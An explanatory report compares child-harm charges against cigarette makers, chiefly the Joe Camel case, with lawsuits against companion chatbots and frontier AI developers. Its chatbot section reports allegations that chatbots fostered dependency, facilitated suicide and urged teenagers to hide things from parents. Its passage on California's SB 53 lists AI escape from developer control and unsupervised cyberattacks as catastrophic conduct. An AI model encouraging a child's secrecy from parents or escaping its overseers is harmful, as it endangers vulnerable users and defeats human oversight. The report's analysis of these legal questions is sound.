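# Harm to children as a charge against industries: cigarettes, companion chatbots and frontier AI

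## What it means to accuse an industry of harming children

Campaigners and public officials in the United States have accused several industries of harming children, including cigarette makers in the 1990s, social media companies in the 2020s and makers of AI chatbots since 2024.

The best-known cigarette case concerns Joe Camel, a cartoon camel that the R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company put at the centre of its Camel advertisements from 1987. In May 1997 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, charged that the campaign had led many people under 18 to start or continue smoking. Reynolds denied marketing to minors, according to Portner's *Joe Camel Illegally Targets Minors, FTC Charges* (1997). It dropped the camel the same year.

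The chatbot cases began with teenagers who had talked at length with chatbots and later died. One was Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida whose mother sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI in 2024. Plaintiffs in several suits have alleged that chatbots facilitated suicide or fostered dependency, according to the law firm ZwillGen. On October 14, 2026, a coalition of 40 state attorneys general asked the court handling Character.AI's bankruptcy to protect children in any sale of the business (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). Eight states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the same day, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

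A child-harm charge accuses an industry of knowingly injuring children or recruiting them as customers. The allegation of knowledge distinguishes it from a complaint about an accident.

### Delegitimization

Delegitimization means persuading the public and officials that an industry no longer deserves to be treated as a normal business. Tobacco-control specialists usually call it denormalization. Jarman (2019), who studied the legal side of the strategy, describes it as portraying cigarette makers as a deadly industry and considers singling that industry out to be its basic technique. The companies have fought this in trade and investment disputes with Australia and Uruguay, where they tried to redefine tobacco as a normal good and asked for "fair and equitable treatment".

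Delegitimization moves attention from the smoker's judgment to the company's conduct. Freudenberg (2022), in *Responding to Food Industry Initiatives to Be "Part of the Solution"*, lists advertising to children among the tobacco industry practices that campaigners attacked, along with misleading the public and lying to officials, and proposes treating food companies the same way. Children therefore have a particular place in this strategy, but a campaign can also rely on other charges.

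The loss of standing changes how governments deal with an industry. TobaccoTactics' *FCTC Regulations on the Need to Protect Public Health Policies* describes guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty that ask governments to limit their contact with cigarette makers, refuse partnerships with them and give them no preferential treatment. Freudenberg explains that officials may still talk to the companies but must keep them out of policy deliberations, on the premise that private profit and the public good are irreconcilable.

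Ordinary regulation, by contrast, assumes that the industry should continue. A regulator who limits car exhaust takes for granted that people should go on making cars, consults the manufacturers, and regards a company that obeys as one in good standing. A claim for damages is narrower still, because an injured person wants money from a particular defendant and payment closes the matter. Either can help to delegitimize an industry, for instance when a trial makes internal documents public, but neither is enough to do so by itself. In August 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety and then, Levy reports, urged its competitors to adopt similar safety measures. Meta thus went on helping to shape its industry's rules, a role that the treaty guidelines deny to cigarette makers.

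Even for tobacco the process was slow. *Discursive Struggles and Contested Stigma Extensions*, a study of the American industry, describes a dispute about whether there was harm (1980–1992), then one about who was responsible (1993–2010), then one about new norms (2011–2016), and concludes that the stigma never became complete. The FTC brought its Joe Camel case in the second period, when the dispute was no longer about whether smoking was dangerous. Critics of chatbots have to argue about harm and responsibility at the same time.

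### Three accusations

"OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans," said Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, when the state sued. Bird made two accusations, injury and deception, and campaigners often add a third, recruitment. Each requires different legal proof, and a company may be guilty of one but not the others.

Recruitment means drawing in children as future customers. The usual evidence is youth marketing, meaning advertising or design that attracts minors to a product, whether or not the company admits the aim. The formal complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company* (1997) is a good guide to what an accuser must show. The FTC called the Joe Camel campaign an unfair practice, which meant alleging a substantial injury that young consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. It alleged that Reynolds "knew or should have known"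 that the camel would appeal strongly to people under 18, so it did not have to prove that Reynolds wanted underage customers. It did allege that Reynolds intended to attract "first usual brand" smokers, the trade's term for people settling on their first regular brand, and it argued that many people do this before 18.

Accusers naturally look to company papers for evidence of an intention to reach minors, and the exact wording matters. A 1984 Reynolds report, which TobaccoTactics quotes in *Tobacco Industry Targeting Young People*, described "younger adult smokers" as the only source of replacement smokers. Because the report says "adult", the company can argue that it did not mean minors, and an accuser needs further evidence, such as a paper that names younger ages.

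The FTC had more trouble establishing causation than knowledge or intent. In 1994 a majority of its commissioners had closed an earlier investigation because they found no evidence that the Joe Camel campaign increased smoking among children. The commissioners approved the 1997 complaint by three votes to two. One dissent, the *Statement of Commissioner Mary L. Azcuenaga* (1997), held that the new material did not strengthen the case. Azcuenaga accepted that smoking by children was a serious health issue but did not think the evidence linked it to the advertising. According to the Minnesota Daily, Jodie Bernstein, the FTC's director of consumer protection, thought the agency needed to show only that Joe Camel contributed to children's decisions to smoke.

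When a product injures someone in use, the harm comes from the product itself, not from a habit that an advertisement may have started. The main legal tool is product liability, which makes companies pay for injuries caused by their defective products. Rules vary by state, but a plaintiff generally has to show that a defective design or inadequate warnings caused the injury. The plaintiff does not have to prove that the company meant to hurt anyone. What the company knew, or should have known, matters most in claims of negligence or failure to warn, and evidence that it knew of the danger and carried on can increase the damages. There is also a more basic dispute about whether a chatbot's conversation counts as a product.

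The question of cause here is whether one child would have died without the chatbot's replies, and whether something else in the child's life, or the child's own act, broke the chain of causation. OpenAI told the states that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. That average helps show how large the problem is, but it would be of little use to a court weighing the case of a teenager who spent hours a day with the program. A charge of recruitment needs figures for the whole population, because no single child's story can show that a national campaign raised smoking rates.

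Deception of parents is in some respects the easiest accusation to prove. The FTC asks whether a claim or practice would probably deceive a reasonable consumer in a way that affects a choice about the product. It need not prove an intent to deceive or, according to an outline of its powers from the New York Intellectual Property Law Association (NYIPLA), actual injury. State consumer protection laws differ on both points. When the FTC judges advertising aimed at children, it takes into account their limited ability to spot exaggeration, so an assurance of safety addressed to parents presumably has to be accurate as a parent would understand it.

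Allegations that a chatbot encourages children to keep things from their parents belong mainly under injury, though they resemble allegations that a company deceived parents. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office alleges that Character.AI's chatbots encourage children to hide content from their parents, and Arizona alleges that ChatGPT at times discourages teenagers from confiding in theirs. In both cases the concealment begins with the chatbot's output, which points to a design fault. To show that the company deceived parents, an accuser needs evidence of something the company itself told them or kept from them.

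### Companion chatbots and frontier AI

A companion chatbot is an AI program built or used for ongoing personal, emotional or romantic conversation. Character.AI, for example, offers characters designed to mimic human relationships, some of them presented as therapists or doctors. The definition also covers ChatGPT when people use it as a confidant, as some do, although OpenAI offers it as a general assistant.

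The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, as a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The bill exempts programs used only for customer service and similar business tasks, video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice-operated speakers. New York's law also refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history or start a conversation unprompted. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's definition as slightly broader because it omits both.

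Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify keeps changing, so legislators need a fixed definition. Another California law, SB 53, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* counts about five to eight companies as large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

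Frontier AI risk is the danger of catastrophe from such models, through misuse or loss of human control. SB 53 has a narrower legal version. The statutory text, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, sets a threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The California Assembly's analysis lists the conduct that counts:

- expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
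- a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- escape from the control of the developer or user.

A conversation that contributes to one child's death falls far below the threshold and will rarely resemble anything on the list. The companies overlap much more than the dangers do. OpenAI and Meta have both faced child-harm charges from the states, and Brookings lists both as frontier developers, but not Character.AI. Because of this overlap, some people expect transfer, meaning that concern, allies, legal tools or blame will spread from harm to children to frontier AI risk.

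### The American legal routes

The cases use three main routes. In a private suit, an injured person or a bereaved family sues the company, usually for money. OpenAI faced dozens of these suits by October 2026, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Legislators can also create new grounds for private suits. California's SB 243, for example, lets anyone injured by a violation of the law claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue on the public's behalf, typically under consumer protection law. These suits put more pressure on a company when more states join, and 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, compared with eight in the October suits over ChatGPT. The FTC acts for the federal government. Its commissioners vote to issue a complaint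 when they have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, and an administrative judge then hears the evidence. The FTC stresses that a complaint is not a finding. Its complaint against Reynolds never led to a finding, because the FTC (1999) dismissed it "without prejudice", which left the agency free to bring it again.

States have done much of the work on regulating AI, but Congress could block it through preemption, a federal law's power to cancel or block state laws on the same matter. A bipartisan House draft would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Meanwhile, the White House was offering Congress federal online safety laws and age verification in return for blocking state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. Age verification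 is the strict form of age assurance, which covers any method of estimating or checking a user's age. By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would override state AI laws and also let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

Bargains of this kind often depend on a carve-out, which exempts one subject, such as child safety, from a wider rule. A carve-out for children could preserve a law like SB 243 while still letting the wider rule override SB 53.

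### Five questions for each case

The cases differ in their products, their period and the law behind them. Five questions make them comparable.

1. Who is the victim? It may be a named child, or a population of children visible only in surveys. Some suits include adults as well: the states suing OpenAI say that it deceived them.
2. What did the company know? An internal memo about the danger is much stronger evidence than an argument that the company should have foreseen it.
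3. What evidence linked the product to the harm? Chatbots can leave a transcript of the conversation itself. Nobody has a comparable record of a child looking at a billboard.
4. What remedy followed? Money, a court order, a new statute and a voluntary change are worth different amounts. When Reynolds gave up Joe Camel, the FTC still wanted an enforceable order to stop the company from bringing the campaign back.
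5. Did the remedy change the product for adults?

The fifth question is the easiest to overlook. The order the FTC sought in 1997 would have barred Reynolds from using Joe Camel to advertise to children, required data on underage sales and obliged the company to spend ten years discouraging minors from smoking. Adults could still have bought the same cigarettes. SB 243 protects minors in some ways and all users in others. At least every three hours, operators must remind users to take a break, but only those they know to be minors. They must also have a protocol against suicide and self-harm content for users of every age. The distinction between protecting children and protecting everyone is decisive for frontier AI risk, because limiting a model to adults would not stop it from helping someone build a weapon.

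## Joe Camel and the studies of children, 1988 to 1997

R.J. Reynolds took Joe Camel from France, where a cartoon camel had appeared on a poster for the brand in 1974, and brought the character to the United States for Camel's 75th anniversary. The FTC's complaint dates the first American advertisements to 1987, while Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Camel History* dates the start of the full campaign to the summer of 1988. For the next nine years the camel appeared in magazines, on billboards and in shops, but not in television commercials, which were already illegal for cigarettes. It also appeared on giveaways, and Stanford's collection of tobacco advertising lists baseball caps, fishing lures and card games.

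Cigarette makers said they advertised to win over adults who already smoked another brand. Critics doubted this because the industry spent $3.27 billion on advertising and promotion in 1988, though only about 10% of smokers changed brands in a given year. These figures give the critics some support, but a company may also advertise to keep the customers it has. Little research on how very young children understood such advertising had been published before December 1991.

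### Three papers in JAMA

On December 11, 1991, JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, published three studies of the campaign. The best known, *Brand Logo Recognition by Children Aged 3 to 6 Years* (Fischer, Schwartz and colleagues, 1991), tested 229 children at ten preschools in Augusta and Atlanta, Georgia. A researcher named the 12 products pictured on a game board, then handed the child logo cards one at a time, in random order, to place on the matching product. The 22 logos came from children's brands, adult brands and the advertising for Camel and Marlboro, and none of them contained a visual clue to the product. The researcher said "That's good" whether or not the child was right. A child guessing at random would match about one card in 12, or 8.3%, correctly.

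Overall, 51.1% of the children matched Old Joe, as people then called the character, to the cigarette. The rates for the other four cigarette logos ranged from 18% to 32.8%. Deseret News printed the results by age, shown here with the number of children in each group.

| Age | Children tested | Matched Old Joe to a cigarette | Matched the Disney Channel logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79 | 30.4% | 86.1% |
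| 4 | 67 | 41.8% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 60 | 73.3% | 96.7% |
| 6 | 23 | 91.3% | 100% |

The famous comparison with Mickey Mouse rests on the bottom row. Only 23 of the children were six, so 91.3% means 21 children. Fischer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two logos at that age, but they could easily have missed a real one in so small a group. Younger children recognised the Disney logo much more often than the camel. Some retellings get this wrong, including the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Joe Camel*, which reverses the result by stating that more children could recognise the camel than Mickey Mouse. However, the camel was harder to match, because nothing about a camel's face suggests a cigarette, while the Disney logo was a silhouette of Mickey Mouse and the right answer was a picture of him.

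Children who lived with a smoker or watched more television did no better at matching the cigarette logos than other children. Fischer and colleagues concluded that the children had most likely learned the logos from billboards, shop displays, sponsored events and branded goods. They acknowledged that they had recruited whichever preschoolers were available, which left out children cared for at home, and that they had no independent way to check that the matching game measured what they intended.

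DiFranza, Richards and colleagues (1991), in *RJR Nabisco's cartoon camel promotes camel cigarettes to children*, studied the age group that takes up smoking. They compared high school students from five regions of the United States with adults aged 21 and over from Massachusetts. Among the students, 97.7% had seen Joe Camel before, compared with 72.2% of the adults, and 93.6% could name the brand, compared with 57.7%. The students also found the advertisements more appealing. Part of the gap could reflect where the adults lived, since they all came from one state, though the 36-point difference in naming the brand is large to explain that way.

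The most damaging figure in the controversy came from the same paper, which reported that Camel's share of the illegal children's cigarette market had risen from 0.5% to 32.8%, worth an estimated $476 million a year. The low figure came from seven surveys between 1976 and 1988, covering 3,400 smokers in junior and senior high school, and the high one from the researchers' own survey in the 1990–91 school year, according to *Studies Reveal Camel Cigarette Cartoon May Entice Young Children To Smoke* (Flax, 1992).

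John Pierce of the University of California, San Diego, led the third study, which used surveys in California. Flax reports that his team found very young teenagers more likely to recognise Camel advertisements than older teenagers or adults. This pattern is evidence against a company's claim that it advertises to adults, but it may mean only that cartoons attract young people, whatever the advertiser intended.

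### How many young smokers chose Camel

Reynolds disputed the numbers. When the FTC charged it in 1997, the company said that only 3.1% of teenage smokers chose Camel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Joe Camel' Ads Illegally Target Youths, FTC Says*. The same article gives two widely different official estimates, one from the FTC and one from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency.

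| Who gave the figure | Period | Camel's share of underage smokers |
|---|---|---|
| DiFranza and colleagues, from earlier surveys | 1976–1988 | about 0.5% or less |
| Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids | 1979 | 2.4% |
| FTC | 1987 | under 3% |
| DiFranza and colleagues, own survey | 1990–1991 | 32.8% |
| CDC | 1993 | 13.3% |
| FTC | 1993 | 13% to 16% |
| R.J. Reynolds | stated in 1997 | 3.1% |

DiFranza's team probably underestimated Camel's starting share and overestimated its final one. The official figures still show a large rise, to at least four times the earlier level, but far less than the 65-fold increase the JAMA paper implied. If the CDC's figure for the share is closer to the truth, the calculation that produced $476 million gives about $193 million. The company's figure of 3.1% is less than a quarter of the CDC's.

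Reynolds also argued that Joe Camel had "not made Camel the brand of choice of underage smokers". This was true, since 60% of teenage smokers preferred Marlboro in 1993. But a campaign can recruit many minors without making its brand the market leader, and Camel's share among teenagers was at least roughly double its share among adults.

### From recognition to a first cigarette

The case against the campaign depended on four claims: children recognised the camel, they liked what it stood for, those who smoked chose Camel, and some smoked who otherwise would not have. Fischer's study addressed only recognition, and his team said its results could not be used to predict the children's later behaviour.

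Two marketing researchers then tested whether children who recognised cigarette advertising symbols also liked cigarettes. Richard Mizerski studied children of the same ages, three to six. In *The relationship between cartoon trade character recognition and attitude toward product category* (1995), he confirmed that many of them linked Joe Camel to cigarettes and that recognition tended to grow with age. Older children had a better opinion of the other products but a worse opinion of cigarettes. For *Young Children's Perceptions of Cigarette Brand Advertising Symbols* (1995), Lucy Henke interviewed children aged three to eight, using methods that did not depend on how well they could speak. Whether or not they recognised the symbols, the children reported that they disliked cigarettes, thought them "bad for you" and did not consider them a product for children.

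These results are fair evidence against the view that recognising Joe Camel at six is a first step towards smoking, but they are a much weaker defence of the campaign. Mizerski warned that the children might have given the answers they thought the adult wanted. Disapproval at six is also a poor guide to what the same child will think at 14, when friends matter more and health lessons less. The high school students in DiFranza's study found the advertisements appealing.

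Readers may reasonably ask who funded the studies on both sides. The American Cancer Society and Doctors Ought to Care, a physicians' group that campaigned against smoking, paid for Fischer's work. Fischer later served as an expert witness for three states suing the industry. The abstracts of Mizerski's and Henke's papers name no funder.

The evidence on brand choice was better, and even some sceptics accepted it. But it doesn't establish that the campaign led more children to smoke, because a 15-year-old who picks Camel but would otherwise have smoked Marlboro adds to Camel's share without adding to the number of smokers. National surveys showed no sudden jump in smoking while Camel's share was climbing. In the high school class of 1989, 28.6% had smoked in the previous month, compared with 29.4% in the class of 1990. Two years are too few to settle whether the campaign increased smoking,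 and other influences could have hidden a small rise.

Cigarette companies made this point to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), arguing that the research it cited was mainly about brand choice. In 1996 the agency issued rules that would have reduced much cigarette advertising to plain text. It replied to the companies that children have little motive to weigh the printed facts in an advertisement and respond instead to pictures and characters, so a figure like Joe Camel can influence them much as an admired friend might. The FDA also relied on 1994 reviews by the Surgeon General and the Institute of Medicine, and concluded that advertising played "a material role" in minors' decisions to use tobacco.

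One experiment that the FDA described measured smoking itself. Researchers in Vermont, New York and Montana gave some students anti-smoking lessons and gave others the same lessons plus four years of television and radio messages. By the final year, students who received both were 35% less likely than the others to have smoked in the past week. Teenagers' smoking evidently responds to a media campaign, but the experiment could not show whether it responds as strongly to cigarette advertising.

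The best evidence was published in 1998, too late for any of the decisions about Joe Camel. Pierce and colleagues (1998) followed adolescents from 1993, when they had never smoked and showed no inclination to, until 1996. Those who had a favourite cigarette advertisement, or who owned or were willing to use a promotional item, were more likely to have moved towards smoking. Starting with children who were not inclined to smoke deals with an obvious objection to the earlier surveys, that smokers notice cigarette advertisements because they smoke. In a later article, Pierce, Gilpin and Choi cite an estimate from this kind of evidence that advertising and promotion account for 34% of new experimentation. The estimate assumes that the whole association is causal, but a teenager who has a favourite cigarette advertisement may differ from classmates in ways the researchers did not measure.

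In *The Historical Significance of Joe Camel* (2000), the economist John Calfee argued that the campaign had little or no effect on smoking beyond moving young smokers from one brand to another, and that its real influence was on politics and the law. Pierce and Calfee disagree less than they seem to, because Pierce measured cigarette promotion in general and Calfee was judging one brand's advertisements. Reviews of the wider research have since concluded with growing confidence that cigarette marketing increases smoking among the young. No one knows how many children smoked because of Joe Camel.

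### The first attempts to stop the campaign

When the JAMA papers appeared, health groups called for action without waiting for better evidence. The American Heart Association, the American Lung Association and the American Cancer Society asked the FTC to act against the advertisements, and JAMA's editor, George Lundberg, called on Congress to ban all tobacco advertising. In 1992 Surgeon General Antonia Novello and the American Medical Association asked Reynolds to retire the character voluntarily. The request was unusual, and Novello had no power to enforce it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Goodby to 'Old Joe'* noted.

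Reynolds kept using Joe Camel and challenged the research. Fischer had expected his study to matter in the debate over tobacco advertising, as he wrote in *Science and Subpoenas* (1997), but he had not expected a three-year court fight over his files. The company even sought the names of the preschoolers in the study. The court let Reynolds examine every document but kept the children's identities confidential, according to Fischer's *Marlboros and Milkshakes* (1998). A company accused on the basis of a study is entitled to check the data, but the children's names would have added little to that check, and demanding them could well make other researchers and parents hesitate to take part in such studies.

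Janet Mangini, a family lawyer in San Francisco, sued Reynolds in December 1991 to end the campaign. The trial court dismissed her case, holding that the federal law on cigarette labelling and advertising preempted it. An appeal court disagreed, and Reynolds appealed to the California Supreme Court. The attorneys general of more than 20 states supported Mangini there, arguing that advertising aimed directly at children would be unfair under both federal and state law. In 1994 the court ruled unanimously that she could proceed. The ruling gave her lawyers the right to demand the company's papers, but it did not establish that Reynolds had targeted children.

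The same year, by contrast, the FTC voted three to two to close its investigation. It already had figures on Camel's growing share of the underage market, according to the Los Angeles Times. In a joint statement, which Azcuenaga attached to her later dissent, the majority accepted that many people would find a link between the campaign and increased smoking intuitive, but said that "the evidence to support that intuition is not there". In other words, the figures showed which brand underage smokers chose, and the majority wanted evidence on whether the campaign led children to start smoking.

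James Johnston, Reynolds' chief executive, offered Congress much the same test in 1994. He said he would withdraw the campaign if he thought it would cause young people to smoke, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, and compared Joe Camel to Snoopy selling life insurance. The comparison leaves out that shops could not legally sell cigarettes to children. But given the research available in 1994, the company risked little by proposing the test.

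### What the company's papers contained

Mangini's lawyers obtained several million pages from Reynolds and its advertising agencies. Two of them described the results in Coughlin and Janecek (1998), *A Review of R.J. Reynolds' Internal Documents Produced in Mangini*. Their review is advocacy, and its commentary often goes further than the papers do, but it quotes them at length. Several name exactly the ages that the company said it left alone:

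- In 1973 Claude Teague, a senior researcher, wrote that to survive and prosper "we must get our share of the youth market".
- In 1974 the vice-president of marketing, C.A. Tucker, told the parent company's board that people aged 14 to 24 "represent tomorrow's cigarette business".
- A ten-year forecast of 1976, stamped secret, described 14- to 18-year-olds as a growing part of the smoking population and called for a successful new brand in that market.
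- In July 1980 Gerald Long, a senior executive who later ran the company, reported that its share of smokers aged 14 to 17 had slipped from 21.3% to 19.9%, and hoped that activities planned for the autumn would help.

This interest was commercial. Smokers tended to stay with the first brand they used regularly, and to smoke more as they got older. Marlboro was winning young smokers, so Reynolds could expect to lose market share for decades even if nobody switched brands. A 1987 internal presentation reported that 41% of people who had chosen Marlboro as their first brand in the mid-1970s still smoked it.

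Those papers establish that Reynolds studied underage smokers and wanted more of them in the 1970s. They do not by themselves show that it designed the American cartoon for minors, because all four were written at least seven years before the cartoon appeared. Reynolds also became more guarded in how it referred to people under 18. A September 1980 memo told staff to change the words they used for younger smokers, in speech and in writing, because careless wording could leave a "false impression" of the company's intentions, given its policy of not marketing to children. The company had blacked out the terms to be avoided. Coughlin and Janecek believe they included "new smoker" and "beginning smoker", and treat "younger adult smoker" from then on as a code for teenagers.

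The papers are damaging even if the code theory is wrong. Diane Burrows, the analyst who wrote the 1984 report on replacement smokers, recorded that only 31% of smokers started after 18. Much of her argument concerned 18-year-olds, which helps the company. But anyone who had read her figures knew that a campaign for people choosing their first brand would reach many minors. Coughlin and Janecek overstate the point when they put the share of new smokers under 18 at 90%. The Institute of Medicine report they cite found that 89% of daily smokers had tried a cigarette by 18, while 71% were smoking daily by then.

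About two years before Joe Camel's American launch, according to Coughlin and Janecek, a Reynolds focus group of 18- to 24-year-olds thought the character was aimed at people younger than themselves. A year before the launch, the company's Canadian subsidiary commissioned a study of 15- to 17-year-olds. In March 1992, three months after the JAMA papers, a letter in the company's files gave figures for Camel's sales to smokers aged 12 to 17.

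In a January 1997 press release, Reynolds conceded that in the 1980s it had worried about losing younger smokers "both over and under the age of 18", and attributed the losses largely to a perception that rival cigarettes were better made. That may explain why the company wanted to improve its tobacco, but it is a less convincing explanation of why the company counted 14-year-old smokers.

The studies of children and the company's internal papers were most persuasive together. A Clinton administration document in the files of the Domestic Policy Council put Fischer's recognition rates for three- and six-year-olds close to Teague's remark about the youth market. Children might have recognized Joe Camel only because he was brightly drawn, and Teague's memo, written in 1973, could be dismissed as too old to matter. Together, they suggested that the company had planned to appeal to the young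 and had succeeded, although neither showed that the campaign led children to start smoking. In the AI cases, the closest equivalent to the company's papers is Meta's leaked rules for its chatbots.

### The FTC's second vote and the end of the campaign

According to the FTC, Representative Tim Roemer and 65 other members of the House petitioned it in July 1996 to reopen the case, and seven senators did the same in April 1997. The FTC issued its complaint that May. Jodie Bernstein of the FTC declined to say what new information had changed the result. Internal Reynolds documents had become public through litigation since 1994, and critics of the industry thought they strengthened the case. Two of the three commissioners who voted for the complaint had not been on the commission for the earlier decision.

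Neither dissenter had changed position. Starek (1997), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Roscoe B. Starek, III*, still saw insufficient evidence that the campaign was likely to cause children to begin or continue smoking. He also objected to the timing. A federal court had just struck down the FDA's advertising restrictions, an appeal was pending, and the states were negotiating with the industry, so others might soon obtain most of what the FTC wanted. Azcuenaga disagreed with him about the timing and thought the case was in the public interest. She added that she could still find against Reynolds if the evidence at the hearing proved the charge.

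Reynolds called the complaint "unprecedented, unfounded and unwarranted", and in mid-June it sued the FTC for allegedly breaking its own procedures, according to the Reporters Committee's *RJR sues FTC to retaliate for attacks against Joe Camel* (1997). Reynolds could also have pleaded freedom of speech, but Laurence Tribe, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, expected that defence to fail because the First Amendment does not protect advertising a product to people who may not legally buy it. The company ended the campaign in July, so no court had to decide the question.

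R.J. Reynolds had several reasons to drop Joe Camel by then. Being persuaded by the research was probably not among the main ones, since the JAMA papers had been in print for more than five years. The FTC's complaint cannot fully explain the decision either, because the industry had already offered to give up Joe Camel in its talks with the state attorneys general when the FTC acted, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ftc Moves To Snuff Out Joe Camel*. Fischer put the industry's offer in those talks at more than $300 billion. Giving up a cartoon was a small concession next to that sum, particularly since the cartoon was attracting lawsuits.

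San Francisco, Los Angeles, San Jose and ten California counties joined Mangini's case in May 1997, and it was due for trial that December. When Reynolds asked what it would take to settle, her lawyers told it to pull the campaign. The settlement, signed on September 5, describes the case as "an early, significant and unique driver" of the controversy that led to the decision to end the campaign. That description isn't impartial evidence, because Mangini's side had good reason to want it and Reynolds lost nothing by agreeing to it. Still, it presents the suit as only one part of a wider pressure, which is consistent with the rest of the record.

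Reynolds also paid $10 million to the cities and counties, mainly for campaigns against youth smoking, and agreed to the public release of its papers on youth marketing. Most of those papers reached the public after the Joe Camel campaign had ended. Until then, they had put pressure on Reynolds mainly because a jury was going to see them. The settlement bound only Reynolds, but a 1998 agreement between the states and the major cigarette makers banned cartoons from cigarette advertising. The cities and counties kept all their own claims against Reynolds, which they were pursuing in a separate suit against the whole industry.

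## What the youth charge won against cigarettes, and what it left on sale

While the FTC was deciding what to do about one cartoon, the FDA was trying to gain authority over the whole cigarette industry. Its commissioner, David Kessler, gave his reasons in a speech at Columbia University's law school, which Senator Paul Simon had printed in the Congressional Record as *Dr. David A. Kessler's Speech on Tobacco* (1995). Although smoking kills adults, Kessler argued, nicotine addiction is "a pediatric disease" because it usually begins in the teenage years, and a person who has not started smoking by 19 is unlikely ever to start.

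The phrase countered the industry's main defence, that adults freely choose to smoke. Kessler said that between a third and a half of adolescents who try even a few cigarettes soon smoke regularly, and that seven in ten young smokers regret having started. On this view, a 40-year-old smokes because they started at 15 without expecting to become addicted. The argument also gave the FDA a manageable task, which was to try to keep the next generation from starting. Kessler thought a ban was unworkable with some 40 million addicted smokers.

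Kessler's complaint covered product design as well as advertising. The largest American maker of smokeless tobacco had developed low-nicotine pouches for beginners who could not tolerate its stronger products. Its marketing department had drawn a chart with arrows leading from the pouches to its strongest brand.

### A rule for children only

The focus on children was also good politics. In *Tobacco Unregulated*, a review of Kessler's memoir, Gilhooley (2002) recounts that President Clinton's consultant Dick Morris ran polls and concluded that only a "kids-only" rule was viable. Anything that affected adult smoking might be "political suicide". Kessler wanted more than a kids-only rule. He cared more about establishing the FDA's authority than about any particular rule, and he and his staff had discussed gradually lowering the nicotine in cigarettes to wean smokers off it.

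The FDA proposed its rule in August 1995 and received more than 95,000 individual comments, a record for the agency, according to *Saving Our Children from Tobacco* (1996). The final rule, *Regulations Restricting the Sale and Distribution of Cigarettes and Smokeless Tobacco* (1996), set a national minimum age of 18 and required shops to check photo ID. It confined vending machines and self-service displays to places that minors could not enter, and ended free samples and branded hats and T-shirts. It also banned billboards within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. The FDA hoped to halve teenage smoking in seven years, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

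The rule let adults go on buying the same cigarettes. The FDA said it had not banned them because between 77% and 92% of the country's 50 million smokers were addicted, doctors could not treat so many people in sudden withdrawal, and a black market might sell something worse. These are good reasons, but they do not explain why the rule left nicotine levels alone when the agency had spent much of its investigation showing that manufacturers controlled them. Clinton's announcement suggests a better explanation. He said the companies still had a right to sell to adults, but "we are drawing the line on children".

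### Defeats in the Senate and the Supreme Court

In June 1997 the cigarette makers and the state attorneys general agreed on a national settlement worth $368.5 billion over 25 years. It needed an act of Congress, partly because it would have limited lawsuits against the companies. Kessler, who had left the FDA by then, urged Congress to reject it because of that protection and because it restricted the FDA's powers.

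Senator John McCain turned the settlement into a tougher bill. It would have cost the industry about $516 billion over 25 years, raised the price of a pack by $1.10, confirmed the FDA's authority and fined the companies if youth smoking did not fall fast enough. The companies withdrew their support and spent about $40 million on advertisements that attacked the bill as a tax increase. On June 17, 1998, 57 senators voted to end debate, three short of the 60 needed, and 42 voted against. Supporters had presented the bill as protection for children, but adult smokers would have paid most of the price increase, and opponents campaigned on that.

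The Supreme Court struck down the FDA's own rule on March 21, 2000, deciding five to four that Congress had never given the agency power over tobacco. The majority reasoned that the FDA could allow a medical device to be sold only if it was safe for its intended use. The FDA had found cigarettes extremely dangerous, so if they were devices, it would have to ban them. Yet Congress had passed several laws that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale. The FDA had argued that a ban would do more harm than good, because smokers would turn to the black market. Justice Breyer, in dissent, thought the agency could take that into account.

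Gilhooley believes the FDA might have won if it had claimed authority only over smoking by the young. That is possible, since the agency needed just one more vote. But nicotine acts on an adult's body much as it does on a teenager's, so it would have been hard to argue that a cigarette was a drug only when a minor smoked it. Restricting the rule to children made it popular but did not solve this problem, because the evidence of danger applied to everyone.

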